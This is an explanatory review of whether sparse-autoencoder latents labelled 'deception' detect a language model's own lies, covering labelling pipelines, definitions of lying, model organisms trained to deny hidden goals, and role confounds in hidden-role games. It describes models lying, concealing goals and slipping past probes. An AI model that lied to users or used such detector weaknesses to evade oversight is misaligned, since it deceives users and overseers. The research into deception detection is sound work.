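# Sparse-autoencoder latents for deception as a topic and for a language model's own lies

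## How a dictionary latent is found and labelled

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few entries from a large learned list, called a dictionary. The entries, called latents, often match something a person can name, such as a topic or a grammatical form. A dictionary can hold between sixteen thousand and a million latents, so researchers usually have another language model name them. Some are named "deception and betrayal" or a close variant.

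An *own-lie latent* fires when the model itself asserts something it represents as false, whatever the subject. Such a latent would be useful for AI safety because it would work as a lie detector. A *topic latent* fires on any text about deceit, such as a novel about a con man, whoever deceives and whether or not the model is speaking. Both kinds can be given the same label. In a 2025 experiment called Secret Agenda, latents with deception labels mostly did not fire while Gemma and Llama models lied, though other researchers have found a few similarly labelled latents that did distinguish deceivers from honest players. How surprising the Secret Agenda result is depends on what the labels meant, and so on how people build dictionaries and label their latents.

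### From activations to latents

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for each token, called an *activation*. Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, has 42 layers and 3,584 numbers in each activation. A single number seldom has a clear meaning. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) sets out the usual hypothesis, which is called superposition. Under this hypothesis, the model represents more concepts than an activation has numbers by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap.

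An SAE tries to recover those directions. The version that matters most here comes from Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a large set of dictionaries that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 models. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of strengths, one per latent:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

For each latent, the encoder multiplies x by one row of the matrix W_enc and adds a constant, which gives a raw score z. The function σ then sets low scores to zero. Early SAEs used ReLU, which zeroes negative scores and keeps positive ones. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, in which every latent has its own learned threshold θ:

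JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

With a threshold of 2, JumpReLU keeps a raw score of 7 but sets a raw score of 1.5 to 0, whereas ReLU would keep the 1.5. A JumpReLU latent reported as inactive may therefore still have had a weak positive score.

The decoder rebuilds the activation from the strengths. Each latent i owns a direction dᵢ, a column of the matrix W_dec, and the reconstruction is

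x̂ = b_dec + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … 

Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise a loss with two terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term counts the latents with non-zero strength, and λ sets the penalty for each one. Without this penalty, the network could use thousands of latents for every token, and none would need to mean anything. The reconstruction becomes very inaccurate if the penalty is too high. In practice, fewer than one latent in a hundred is active on a given token.

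This loss has no term for meaning or honesty. A direction gets a place in the dictionary if it reduces the reconstruction error on the training text by enough to outweigh the sparsity penalty it adds. Something the model represents only rarely, or only in kinds of text missing from the training set, may never get its own latent. It then ends up in the leftover error x − x̂, or spread thinly across latents with other labels.

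### Probes, AUROC and steering

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on activations, or on latent strengths, to predict a label such as "lie". The common form is logistic regression, which Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, write as P(lie) = σ(w·h + b). Here h is the vector under study, w and b are learned, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, a study of language models playing a game of hidden impostors, trained such probes on layer 20 of Microsoft's 40-layer Phi-4. One training set used the same questions under instructions to pretend to be honest and under instructions to pretend to be dishonest. They recorded activations on the last ten tokens of each example and held back a fifth of the data for testing. Unlike a probe, an SAE is trained without labels,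 so somebody has to work out afterwards what each latent responds to.

*AUROC* is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two lies score 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest answers score 0.5 and 0.1. The lie scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. A detector with an AUROC far below 0.5 ranks cases backwards, so reversing its scores would make it useful. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so a high value is not enough to determine how many honest answers a working alarm would flag.

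*Steering* means changing a latent or a direction while the model writes and observing how the text changes. To hold latent i at a chosen strength m, the experimenter adds (m − fᵢ)dᵢ to the activation at each token. Steering tests what a direction does, whereas probes and latent readings give correlations. The strength is hard to choose because a small change may have no effect and a large one produces nonsense.

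### How a latent gets its name

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe an open pipeline typical of the field. They first run the model over 10 million tokens of web text and record where and how strongly each latent fires. Many latents yield few or no examples. In a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, 30% fired fewer than 200 times on this text and 15% never fired.

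To label a latent, the pipeline picks 40 excerpts on which it fired, each 32 tokens long, then marks the tokens it fired on and lists how strongly it fired on each. A labelling model, here Llama 3.1 70B, reads the excerpts and writes a short phrase called the *automatic label*. Labelling a million latents this way costs about $200.

The last step tests the label on other text. In *detection* scoring, another language model gets the label and a set of excerpts and judges which ones make the latent fire. *Fuzzing* tests individual tokens by having the model distinguish tokens correctly marked as firing from those wrongly marked. An older method, *simulation*, has the model predict the latent's strength at every token and correlates the predictions with the real values. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) gives typical detection settings of 50 firing excerpts, drawn evenly from ten bands of strength,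 and 50 random excerpts for contrast.

A latent's label depends on which excerpts the labeller sees. Paulo and colleagues found that using only the strongest firings leads to specific labels that don't fit the rest of what the latent responds to. If the excerpts are sampled evenly across all strengths, the label can become too broad to mean much. Many pipelines combine the two approaches. The protocol in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, gives the labeller up to ten of the strongest excerpts plus five from each quarter of the strength range. Other pipelines rely on the strongest firings, which were also the source of the Goodfire labels that Golechha and Garriga-Alonso used in the *Among Us* study.

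### Why the label tends to name a topic

Latent 7,212 is an invented example from a dictionary trained on web pages. It fires most strongly on a report on a fraud trial, a plot summary in which a spy betrays his brother, an advice column about an unfaithful husband and a sermon on false witness. The labeller reads these passages and writes "deception and betrayal", which summarises them well.

In all of those excerpts, though, a human author describes someone else's deception, and the model whose activations went into the dictionary only read the text. The labeller also has no information about what that model represented as true. If an excerpt contains a falsehood, such as a company's denial that its product was dangerous, the 32 tokens don't show whether the model took the denial for a lie, for the truth, or for neither. An excerpt of about two dozen words also often leaves out the fact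 that would expose the falsehood. Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to do poorly on latents that depend on longer text, and a latent that tracks a gap between belief and assertion would very likely be one of those.

Suppose that latent 7,212 also fires when a chatbot knowingly gives a user a wrong answer, at a strength of 6, compared with 40 for the fraud trial. A labeller that receives only the top excerpts will never see this. One that also receives weaker firings will see it only if the text collection includes such chatbot answers, and ordinary web text mostly does not. So a latent that fires only on deception as a topic can get the same label as one that also fires when a chatbot lies.

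The labeller could also make the opposite mistake with a latent in the same dictionary that tracks the model's own lies. On web text, with no assistant present to lie, the latent might fire on corporate denials and boastful product pages, and the labeller might call it "promotional language". A researcher who searched the labels for "deception" would then miss it.

Scoring does not catch either error. The label "deception and betrayal" will do well on a detection test if the excerpts where the latent doesn't fire are chosen at random, because a recipe or a football report is easy to tell from a fraud trial. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) illustrates the general problem with a hypothetical latent that fires on "Tom" only when "Hello" comes before it. If every "Tom" in the data follows "Hello", the labeller will miss the condition, and the label will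 still get a perfect score. Similarly, latent 7,212 fires on deceit only when somebody other than the model is doing it, and its label leaves out that condition.

Better prompts help a little. The relabelling procedure in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the labeller ten documents on which the latent fires and ten on which it does not, and instructs it to read the words before the marked tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* adds harder negatives to the scoring by including excerpts on which a latent with a similar direction fires instead. Either change could separate "fraud" from "marital infidelity", but separating a latent for deception as a topic from one for the model's own lies requires text in which the model is the speaker and the experimenter knows what the model represents as true.

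### Labels from what a latent does to the output

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) also describes two ways to label a latent by its effect on what the model writes. The method that needs less computation multiplies the latent's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation into a score for every word in its vocabulary. A labelling model then receives the 50 words with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest. The other method runs the model on 32 short random prompts, clamps the latent to a high strength and lists the words whose scores change most.

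A label based on the text that activates a latent can differ from one based on the latent's effect on the model's output. For example, one latent fires mainly on text about business competition but pushes the model towards words about war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". In a comparison of text-based and output-based labels for 100 Gemma Scope latents whose labels had passed their tests, the two labels matched in 41 cases. In 23 they described different but compatible aspects, in another 23 the output label was a more general version of the text label, and in 13 they had no clear relation.

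Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested how well labels describe a latent's effect on the model's output. They steered the model with the labelled latent and with two random ones, then had a judge model pick which of the three sets of texts matched the label. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. For Gemma 2 latents of the kind this literature mostly uses, labels based on text that activates the latent passed 49.2% of the time. Labels from the vocabulary method did better, at 56.5%, but still failed often.

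Labellers can also use text that the model writes under steering. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports on a latent labelled "AI self-disclaimer". Blind labellers who read the text on which it fired most described a topic, while those who read text written under strong steering described a structure that the model applied across topics. The steered text told them more about what the latent does. This is one latent, so it shows only that the two procedures can produce different labels.

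The output method may work less well for a model's own lies than for deception as a topic. Boosting a topic latent should make words like "betrayed" and "fraud" more likely. But a model that lies about a date writes a false date, so a latent for the model's own lies might have no typical vocabulary. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may struggle with latents that words do not naturally express. Their example is position in the text, and knowingly saying something false seems likely to be another.

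### How often labels are wrong

The best recent estimates suggest that a label picked at random is about as likely to be misleading as informative. In *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three experts sorted all 16,384 latents of a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B and counted 45% to 51% as well explained. Most of the others fired on text with no common pattern, so no labeller could have described them well. The exact percentages are not very reliable, because each expert gave a final verdict by hand on only about a hundred latents and a classifier extended those judgments to the rest. On a reference set that one of the researchers compiled with help from a language model, the hand judgments scored between 0.60 and 0.65, where 1 is perfect, and the extended ones scored between 0.23 and 0.29.

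Other measurements give similar results. An informal check in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* found that about half the latents had nearly perfect labels and the other half had labels that were too broad, to varying degrees. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also ran a lenient test of how well labels describe the input that makes a latent fire. A language model used the label to write five sentences that should make the latent fire and five that should not, and the label passed if the first five produced a higher average activation. On Gemma 2, labels based on text that made the latent fire passed about 57% of the time. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes two labels that failed. A latent labelled as responding to web development instructions did not fire on text written to fit that label, because it responded to the programming language Dart. Another, labelled as responding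 to third-person singular verbs, responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

Even when a label names the right concept, the latent may not fire on all the text the label describes. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, took latents of Google's newer Gemma 3 27B whose labels described content and which fired on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it. These latents failed to fire on a reworded English version 14.8% of the time at layer 16 and 7.3% at layer 53. On the same content in Serbian, they failed 21.0% and 30.1% of the time. Karne checked only the final token of each sentence, so some of the latents counted as failing may have fired a few words earlier. Karne gives "deception" as an example of a label that an auditor might trust too much.

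*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reanalysed 722 latents that researchers had labelled by hand and found only 235 distinct labels, with "plural nouns" covering 101 latents. A keyword search for "deception" may therefore return several latents that behave quite differently from one another. A single concept can also be split arbitrarily between latents. Kim and colleagues describe a latent that fired on words starting with "sta" except for "state", which had its own latent. A deception latent could similarly fail to fire on some cases of deception, and its label would not show the gap.

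Choosing latents by their label scores is no more reliable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same latents repeatedly while varying the text sample, the labelling model and the wording of the label. On Pythia-160M, a very small model, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections, where 0.5 is chance. But on three of their four measures, the ten best-scoring latents from two random draws of excerpts overlapped about as much as chance would predict, or less.

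These studies all measure whether a label predicts when a latent fires, or what effect it has, on fairly ordinary text. They don't measure how often a latent labelled as deception represents deception as a topic and how often it represents the model's own lies. The rate of confusing the two could be much higher than half.

### The dictionaries behind the deception results

Most of the evidence on labelled deception latents comes from two families of dictionaries. It matters whether each one is applied to the activations of a *base model*, trained only to continue text, or a *chat model*, trained further to answer as an assistant.

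| Dictionary | Model | Layers | Latents per dictionary | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B, base | all 26 | 16,384 or 65,536; up to about 1 million at a few layers | Google's pretraining text |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 9B, base | all 42 | 16,384 or 131,072; up to about 1 million at a few layers | the same |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 27B, base | 10, 22, 34 | 131,072 | the same |
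| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 9B, chat | 9, 20, 31 | 16,384 or 131,072 | the same documents inside chat markers |
| Goodfire | Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 19 | 65,536 | LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations |
| Goodfire | Llama 3.3 70B, chat | 50 | 65,536 | LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations |

Lieberum and colleagues trained each Gemma Scope dictionary on 4 to 16 billion tokens from the same mostly English mix that Google used to pretrain the first Gemma models. Layer numbers in later work are worth checking, because Moustafa and colleagues report using the Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 31 of Gemma 2 27B, and the release has none for that layer. If they fed activations from one layer into a dictionary trained on another, their latent readings would be less reliable for reasons unrelated to lying.

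The dictionaries in the row for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B were trained on that model's activations, but hardly any of those came from an assistant in the middle of an answer. Lieberum and colleagues used ordinary pretraining documents, adding the marker that opens a user's turn before each one and the marker that opens the model's turn after it. Each document therefore takes the place of the user's message, and the text ends where the assistant's reply would begin.

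Lieberum and colleagues found some evidence that dictionaries trained on a base model also work on its chat version. They replaced the chat model's activations with reconstructions from the base-model dictionaries while it processed text that it had written. Its next-word predictions got only a little worse, and slightly more so than with dictionaries trained on the chat model. The base-model dictionaries did less well on another measure, the share of the activation that the reconstruction misses. They guess that chat training mostly re-weights directions that the base model already had, and adds some chat-specific ones that have little effect on the next word.

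Those new directions might include an assistant's representation of its own conduct. If the dictionary missed them, an average over all tokens would barely change, since a model can predict a word like "the" correctly without tracking whether it is lying. But web text is full of dialogue and first-person stories, from which a base model may have learned something about speakers who say what they know to be false. An assistant could reuse that representation when it lies, in which case a web-trained dictionary might contain the right latent. So the training text gives a reason to expect gaps but doesn't prove that there are any.

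Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, trained its dictionaries on activations recorded from Llama chat models as they processed real conversations. The conversations came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million exchanges between users and 25 chatbots from 2023. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso list the label "Acts of deception and dishonesty", which could come from any dictionary trained on web text, but also "The assistant should promote and embody honesty" and "The assistant explaining its inability to deceive or have human cognitive capabilities". The dictionaries therefore clearly contain latents about an assistant's conduct. However, the replies in the collection were written by older chatbots, so Llama did not generate any of the false answers they contain.

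*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* describes Gemma Scope 2, a newer Google release that covers the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It adds dictionaries for the chat versions of the models, and transcoders, which are networks that predict the output of a layer's computation from its input so that researchers can trace how one latent feeds another. Karne could analyse all 62 layers of the 27B model, but Neuronpedia, the public website that hosts the labels, had them for only four of those layers. A language model still writes the labels by reading the text on which a latent fires, so a Gemma Scope 2 latent labelled "deception" needs the same testing as latents from earlier releases.

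## What would show that a latent tracks the model's own lies

To find out whether a latent tracks the model's own lies, an experimenter has to compare how strongly the latent activates on text in which the model lies and on text in which it doesn't. This requires a definition of lying that works for a language model and some way to find out what the model believes. The two sets of text should differ only in whether the model lies, but they often also differ in topic, instructions or role.

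### Lies, deception and errors

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as telling someone something you believe to be false, with the intention that they believe it. A lie can therefore turn out to be true. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his captors that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. The comrade is there, but the prisoner has still lied because he believed his statement was false.

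People can also deceive with true statements. Suppose John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she replies that Valentino has been ill for two weeks. That is true, but she went out with him last night. Mary is trying to deceive John without lying to him. An error, by contrast, is a false statement that the speaker believes.

Suppose a chatbot says that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1067. It has made an error if it represents the date as 1067, but it has lied if it represents the date as 1066. It may also represent no particular date and guess a plausible one. Some philosophers say that a person who flatly asserts something without believing it is lying, but this kind of guess contains nothing for an own-lie latent to respond to.

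Researchers who study deceptive models define lying and deception differently. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso define lying as intentionally saying something factually incorrect. However, they instructed the language model that labelled their game transcripts to score lying purely on factual correctness, so an innocent player who misremembered a room could count as a liar. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) define deception without assumptions about belief, to cover output that misrepresents reality, seems strategically misleading or fails to acknowledge uncertainty. Definitions like these are fine for counting misleading outputs but less suitable for testing an own-lie latent, which should not activate when the model is sincerely wrong.

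Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, use a definition that fits the purpose better. They look for a *knowing falsehood*, which is a statement by a model that the model believes to be false. Let C be everything that comes before the assistant's final reply, including any hidden reasoning. The transcript contains a knowing falsehood for a model M if the reply asserts at least one statement s such that

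Bel_M(¬s | C)

In words, M believes in context C that s is false. As with Sartre's prisoner, s may still be true. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive, and it excludes misleading truths like Mary's. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) suggests that an experimenter can still catch some of those by asking follow-up questions and checking whether the model answers with statements it knows are false.

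### Grounds for saying that a model believes something

Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three grounds for ascribing a belief to a model.

- **Contextual evidence.** The context contains clear evidence for the statement. For example, a tool reports that four tests failed, and the model tells the user that they all passed.
- **Neutral elicitation.** The context contains some pressure that experimenters expect to push the model towards denying s. They make the smallest change that removes the pressure. If the model then asserts s with high probability, they conclude that it also believed s under pressure.
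- **Training.** The model does well on a training corpus that it could not have mastered without internalising s. The corpus may be the developer's own, or it may come from researchers who want a *model organism*, a model that they deliberately train to have a known trait such as a hidden goal.

A knowing falsehood is *contextual* if the context contains the evidence against it. A reader can then recognise it from the transcript alone. Every other knowing falsehood is *introspective*, and recognising it requires knowledge of the model. A false claim about a well-known fact, such as the capital of France, is technically introspective, but almost any competent model knows the answer, so the experimenter hardly needs to check.

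Contextual falsehoods are much easier to collect, since one set of labelled transcripts works for many models, but they are weaker evidence that a latent tracks the model's own lie. If a transcript contains both "four tests failed" and "all tests passed", the latent may be responding to the contradiction between the two passages, regardless of who wrote them.

Introspective falsehoods make it possible to compare a lie with a true statement that has the same wording. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe two model organisms that both deny having a particular hidden goal, though only one of them has it. If a latent fires on only one of two identical denials, the wording can't be the reason. But the two models have different weights, so their activations might differ for reasons unrelated to lying. An experimenter can avoid that problem by asking a single organism about a goal it has and a goal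 it lacks, but then the questions differ.

### Problems with ascribing beliefs

Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have the examples they need to test a deception detector. They focus mainly on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause false beliefs to achieve something. They identify three problems with existing examples, all of which they think also arise with falsehoods told knowingly.

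A model's false statement may be a reflex rather than a lie. For example, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may just have learned a response to the name. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) make the same point in *Did you lie?* about a model trained to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes the sky isn't green. It might have come to believe the claim, or it might produce the sentence with no internal sense that it is false. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of publicly available model organisms and found limited evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. If a latent for the model's own lies doesn't activate on one of these models, it may be working correctly.

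Another problem is that a prompt can change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a rival model, and found it very difficult to make Gemini drop that identity. The wording "Pretend you are Qwen" didn't have the same effect. They conclude that the original prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was not a lie.

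A belief elicited with a neutral prompt may not be the one the model holds when it is tested for lying. In one of their tests, Hollinsworth and colleagues ask a model a multiple-choice question ten times and keep the question only if all ten answers agree. They then add a hint about the answer key that favours a different letter. A model that switches its answer may be giving in to pressure, but it may also have taken the hint as evidence and changed its belief. Cooney and colleagues therefore require the model to know that it is lying in the context where it lies, whereas some earlier work counted a statement as a lie if the model held the contrary belief in any context.

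Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and to deny having this goal. With free-tier customers, it behaved like the original model. Their probes flagged 94% of its denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of those to free-tier customers. They suggest that the persona the model adopts with free-tier customers "believes" it has no hidden goal.

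The third problem, role-play, matters so much for the evidence on latents that it needs separate treatment below.

Verifying a model's beliefs is also circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge, because anyone who shows that a model believes something other than what it says has already detected a lie. Researchers can therefore test detectors only on lies that some other method can expose. The most convincing evidence of a belief is behaviour that depends on it. For example, one of Cooney and colleagues' model organisms believes that the user is a woman. The model denies knowing the user's gender when asked directly, but uses feminine endings when asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French.

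### Whether a false claim in a game is a lie

Much of the evidence on deception latents comes from games in which a model has a secret role and claims to have another. Some philosophers' views imply that such claims needn't be lies. Thomas Carson holds that a liar must warrant, or implicitly guarantee, that a statement is true. Two cynical negotiators who both expect false statements about their highest price give no such guarantee, so on his view they don't lie. The seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius thought that nobody can lie to a person who has expressly consented to hear untruths, as the players of a hidden-role game arguably have.

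Smith and colleagues raise a related doubt, that a model that appears to lie may only be writing fiction. In one of their examples, a prompt from MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, casts the model as a secret service agent with a security breach to hide from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded by describing its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a piece of fiction would. The only real person involved is whoever wrote the prompt, and the model may not intend to mislead that person. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would probably write prompts like those in MASK, it very often guessed an AI researcher or engineer, often one working on safety.

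However, an actor's audience knows that the lines are fiction, while the other players in a hidden-role game don't know which statements are false. An impostor who claims to have been in the cafeteria wants the other players to believe it, so the statement meets the traditional definition of a lie. Other philosophers don't require an intention to deceive. Arico and Fallis's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* defines lying as saying something you believe to be false while believing that the norm against doing so is in force.

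Studies of ordinary usage don't settle whether a false statement in a hidden-role game is a lie. Arico and Fallis cite an experiment in which people rated statements from 1 (certainly not a lie) to 7 (certainly a lie). Ordinary lies averaged 6.96, and known falsehoods told without intent to deceive averaged 4.70. In another experiment, adults and children often said that a character was lying even though everyone in the story knew the truth. But both groups consistently distinguished lying from pretending when the story had typical features of pretending, such as taking on a role for fun. Players in a hidden-role game also take on roles for fun, but their listeners don't know the truth.

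Golechha and Garriga-Alonso defend games as a proxy for situations in which deception would help an agent achieve its goals, though they concede that the mechanisms of deception might be different outside the game. They gave the models only the rules, with no deceptive personality or examples, and the models developed their own ways to mislead.

Whether the model represents "I am a crewmate" as false when it says it matters more for testing latents than whether the statement is called a lie. The model is an impostor according to the prompt, so the claim contradicts the context and counts as a contextual falsehood, if it is an assertion at all. Smith and colleagues point out that role-play makes this unclear. If the model treats the game as make-believe, everything it says in character may be false, including the character's true statements, and an own-lie latent might fire throughout the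 game. Or fiction may be neither true nor false, and the latent might not fire at all. A latent that doesn't fire during lies in a game might therefore still fire when the model lies to a user, so failing to fire in a game is weaker evidence against an own-lie latent than failing to fire in an ordinary conversation.

### What a "deception" latent might track

If a latent labelled "deception" fires more on lies than on honest answers, it could be tracking the topic of deception, an instruction to deceive, a deceptive role, anyone's act of deceiving, or the model's own false assertion.

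A latent that seems to track a model's lies could plausibly be tracking the instruction to lie instead. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) describes latents that were strongly active under one type of instruction, truthful or deceptive, and suppressed under the other. The answers changed along with the instruction, so these latents could equally be tracking false answers or the instruction.

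An experimenter can separate some of these possibilities by independently varying whether the text discusses deceit and whether the model is lying. For example, a model that knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia can answer "Canberra" or "Sydney" in a geography quiz that never mentions deceit. It can also give a true or a knowingly false account of a famous swindler's crimes.

| What the latent tracks | Deceit discussed, model lies | Deceit discussed, model honest | Deceit not discussed, model lies | Deceit not discussed, model honest |
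|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceit as a topic | fires | fires | silent | silent |
| An instruction to deceive | fires if there is one | fires if there is one, even if the model disobeys | silent unless there is one | silent unless there is one |
| A deceptive role | fires if the model has one | fires if the model has one | fires if the model has one | fires if the model has one |
| Anyone's act of deceiving | fires | fires if the text shows somebody deceiving | fires | silent |
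| The model's own false assertion | fires | silent | fires | silent |

A topic latent and an own-lie latent should activate differently only in the two middle columns, so an experiment that compares lies about a swindler with honest geography answers can't distinguish them.

A latent that fires when the model lies might instead track an instruction to lie, the model's role in a game, or deception by anyone. To rule out the instruction, the experimenter needs lies told without one, or cases in which the model disobeys it. To rule out the role, the experimenter can compare true and false statements by players with the same role. An accurate account by the model of how a swindler fooled his victims should activate a latent for anyone's deception but not one for the model's own lies.

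The best control compares an honest and a deceptive answer to the same prompt, so that the topic, instructions and role are identical. In their answer-key test, Hollinsworth and colleagues run each prompt up to 16 times to get such a pair. A latent that separated these pairs would be a strong candidate for an own-lie latent, as long as the model hadn't believed the hint.

Lies without any discussion of deceit are harder to collect from models that reason in writing. If a model writes "I must hide that I am the impostor" before it answers, its context includes discussion of deceit, and a topic latent may fire. Smith and colleagues warn that a detector validated on such transcripts may pick up only explicit language about deception.

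### A role latent that looks like a lie detector

A good score can be misleading, as in this hypothetical game. Impostors and crewmates make 100 statements each, and players always know when their own statements are false.

| Role | False statements | True statements |
|---|---|---|
| Impostor | 80 | 20 |
| Crewmate | 5 | 95 |

Suppose that a latent fires at the same strength on everything an impostor says and never fires on a crewmate. It catches 80 of the 85 lies and flags only 20 of the 115 true statements. To get its AUROC as a lie detector, pair each lie with each true statement, which gives 85 × 115 = 9,775 pairs. The lie scores higher in 80 × 95 = 7,600 of them. The scores tie in (80 × 20) + (5 × 95) = 2,075 pairs, and each tie counts as half:

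AUROC = (7,600 + 1,037.5) / 9,775 ≈ 0.88

So a latent that tracks only role has an AUROC of 0.88 as a lie detector, because role and lying nearly coincide in this game. With 50 statements in each of the four combinations of role and truthfulness, it would fire on half the lies and half the true statements, and its AUROC would be 0.5. The experimenter can get the same result from the original data by scoring only the impostors' statements. On their 80 lies and 20 true statements, the role latent scores 0.5 and a perfect own-lie latent scores 1.0.

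Scoring latents on how well they separate impostors from crewmates, as Golechha and Garriga-Alonso did, can also make a latent that tracks the model's role look like a better deception detector than one that tracks its lies. If impostors lie in 80% of their statements and crewmates in 5%, a latent that fires exactly when the model lies would have an AUROC of 0.875. A latent that fires on every impostor statement and no crewmate statement would score 1.0.

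In real games, too, lying can depend heavily on a player's role. In *Among Us*, crewmates almost never lied, while impostors sometimes told the truth to gain trust. A probe trained on data from the game scored 1.000 on the deception label, which closely followed the impostor role, but 0.863 on the lying label. A probe that had learned only to detect the role could produce scores like these.

### Why the model has to tell the lie itself

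Text is *on-policy* for a model if that model wrote it, and *off-policy* if it came from a person or another model. Hollinsworth and colleagues' definition doesn't require the model under study to have written the reply. An experimenter can paste someone else's false answer into the assistant's turn, and by this definition the transcript will contain a knowing falsehood for any model that has learned the correct answer.

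A model may represent a falsehood differently when it chooses to tell it than when it reads it. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, expect that internal representations may change when a model actively chooses to lie instead of reproducing existing text. Smith and colleagues imagine a latent that separates true statements from false ones regardless of who produced them. It would be a useful input to a lie detector, but it would also respond to a user's honest mistake.

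Golechha and Garriga-Alonso ran into this with TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions with correct and incorrect answers. Probes trained on deliberate dishonesty did not work on its ready-made false answers, and the researchers suspected that the model was not trying to be dishonest. To check, they gave the model the openings of false answers and let it continue. One false answer was that crossed eyes will get stuck, but the model wrote that they would get tired and sore. The examples are mixed, though, because in another the continuation described a portrait of Henry VIII holding a turkey leg.

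Off-policy text, which the model did not write, can still be useful. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes almost entirely on such text, and the probes still detected the models' own falsehoods. Reading a falsehood and producing one may therefore share some internal representation. But neither success nor failure on off-policy text can show whether a latent tracks the model's own lies.

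Collecting on-policy lies is difficult because models seldom lie without encouragement. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues prompted a model to produce truthful and deceptive answers and used another language model to verify them. About 90% of the prompts yielded a usable pair. They note that the answers aren't strictly on-policy, because they used special prompts to induce the deception and then selected among the answers. With such prompts, a latent may also track the instruction to deceive rather than the lie itself. Another useful check is to present the model's false sentence again as a claim by the user. A latent that fires equally strongly in both cases tracks falsehood in general.

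### Why a deception latent might stay silent during a lie

There are four main explanations for why a latent labelled "deception" might not fire while a model lies. DeLeeuw and colleagues raise versions of the first three below, and the fourth follows from an argument by Smith and colleagues.

The dictionary may contain a latent that tracks the model's own lies but is labeled as something else, such as "promotional language". To find it, the experimenter has to compare how strongly every latent activates on the model's lies and on its honest answers, then test the best candidates on new data, because with tens of thousands of latents, some will separate the two in a small sample by chance.

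**The dictionary may have no latent for the model's own lies.** The model may represent them in a direction that the dictionary never learned. If so, a probe on the raw activations should detect lies that no single latent detects. A probe on all the latents together should do worse than the raw-activation probe, because part of the signal would be in the reconstruction error.

The signal may be spread over many latents, with none of them reliable alone. If so, a probe on all the latents together should do about as well as one on the raw activations. In a comparison on Gemma 2 27B, Moustafa and colleagues found that most of the deception signal survived in the latents taken together. However, a probe can track topic, instructions or role rather than the lie, just as a single latent can, so it needs the same controls.

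**There may be no internal state of lying.** Smith and colleagues compare this to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves and reveals an attack by another. An opponent can recognise the pattern, but the program may have no component that represents discovered attacks, because it finds each move separately by search. Similarly, a model might produce false statements through different mechanisms in different situations, with nothing in common for a latent to track. Even a probe on the raw activations should then fail on kinds of lies it wasn't trained on. Such a failure wouldn't prove there is no shared state, because the probe might have had too little data or read the wrong layer. But if a well-controlled probe does work on new kinds of lies, this explanation becomes much less likely.

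## Reading labelled deception latents while Gemma and Llama lie

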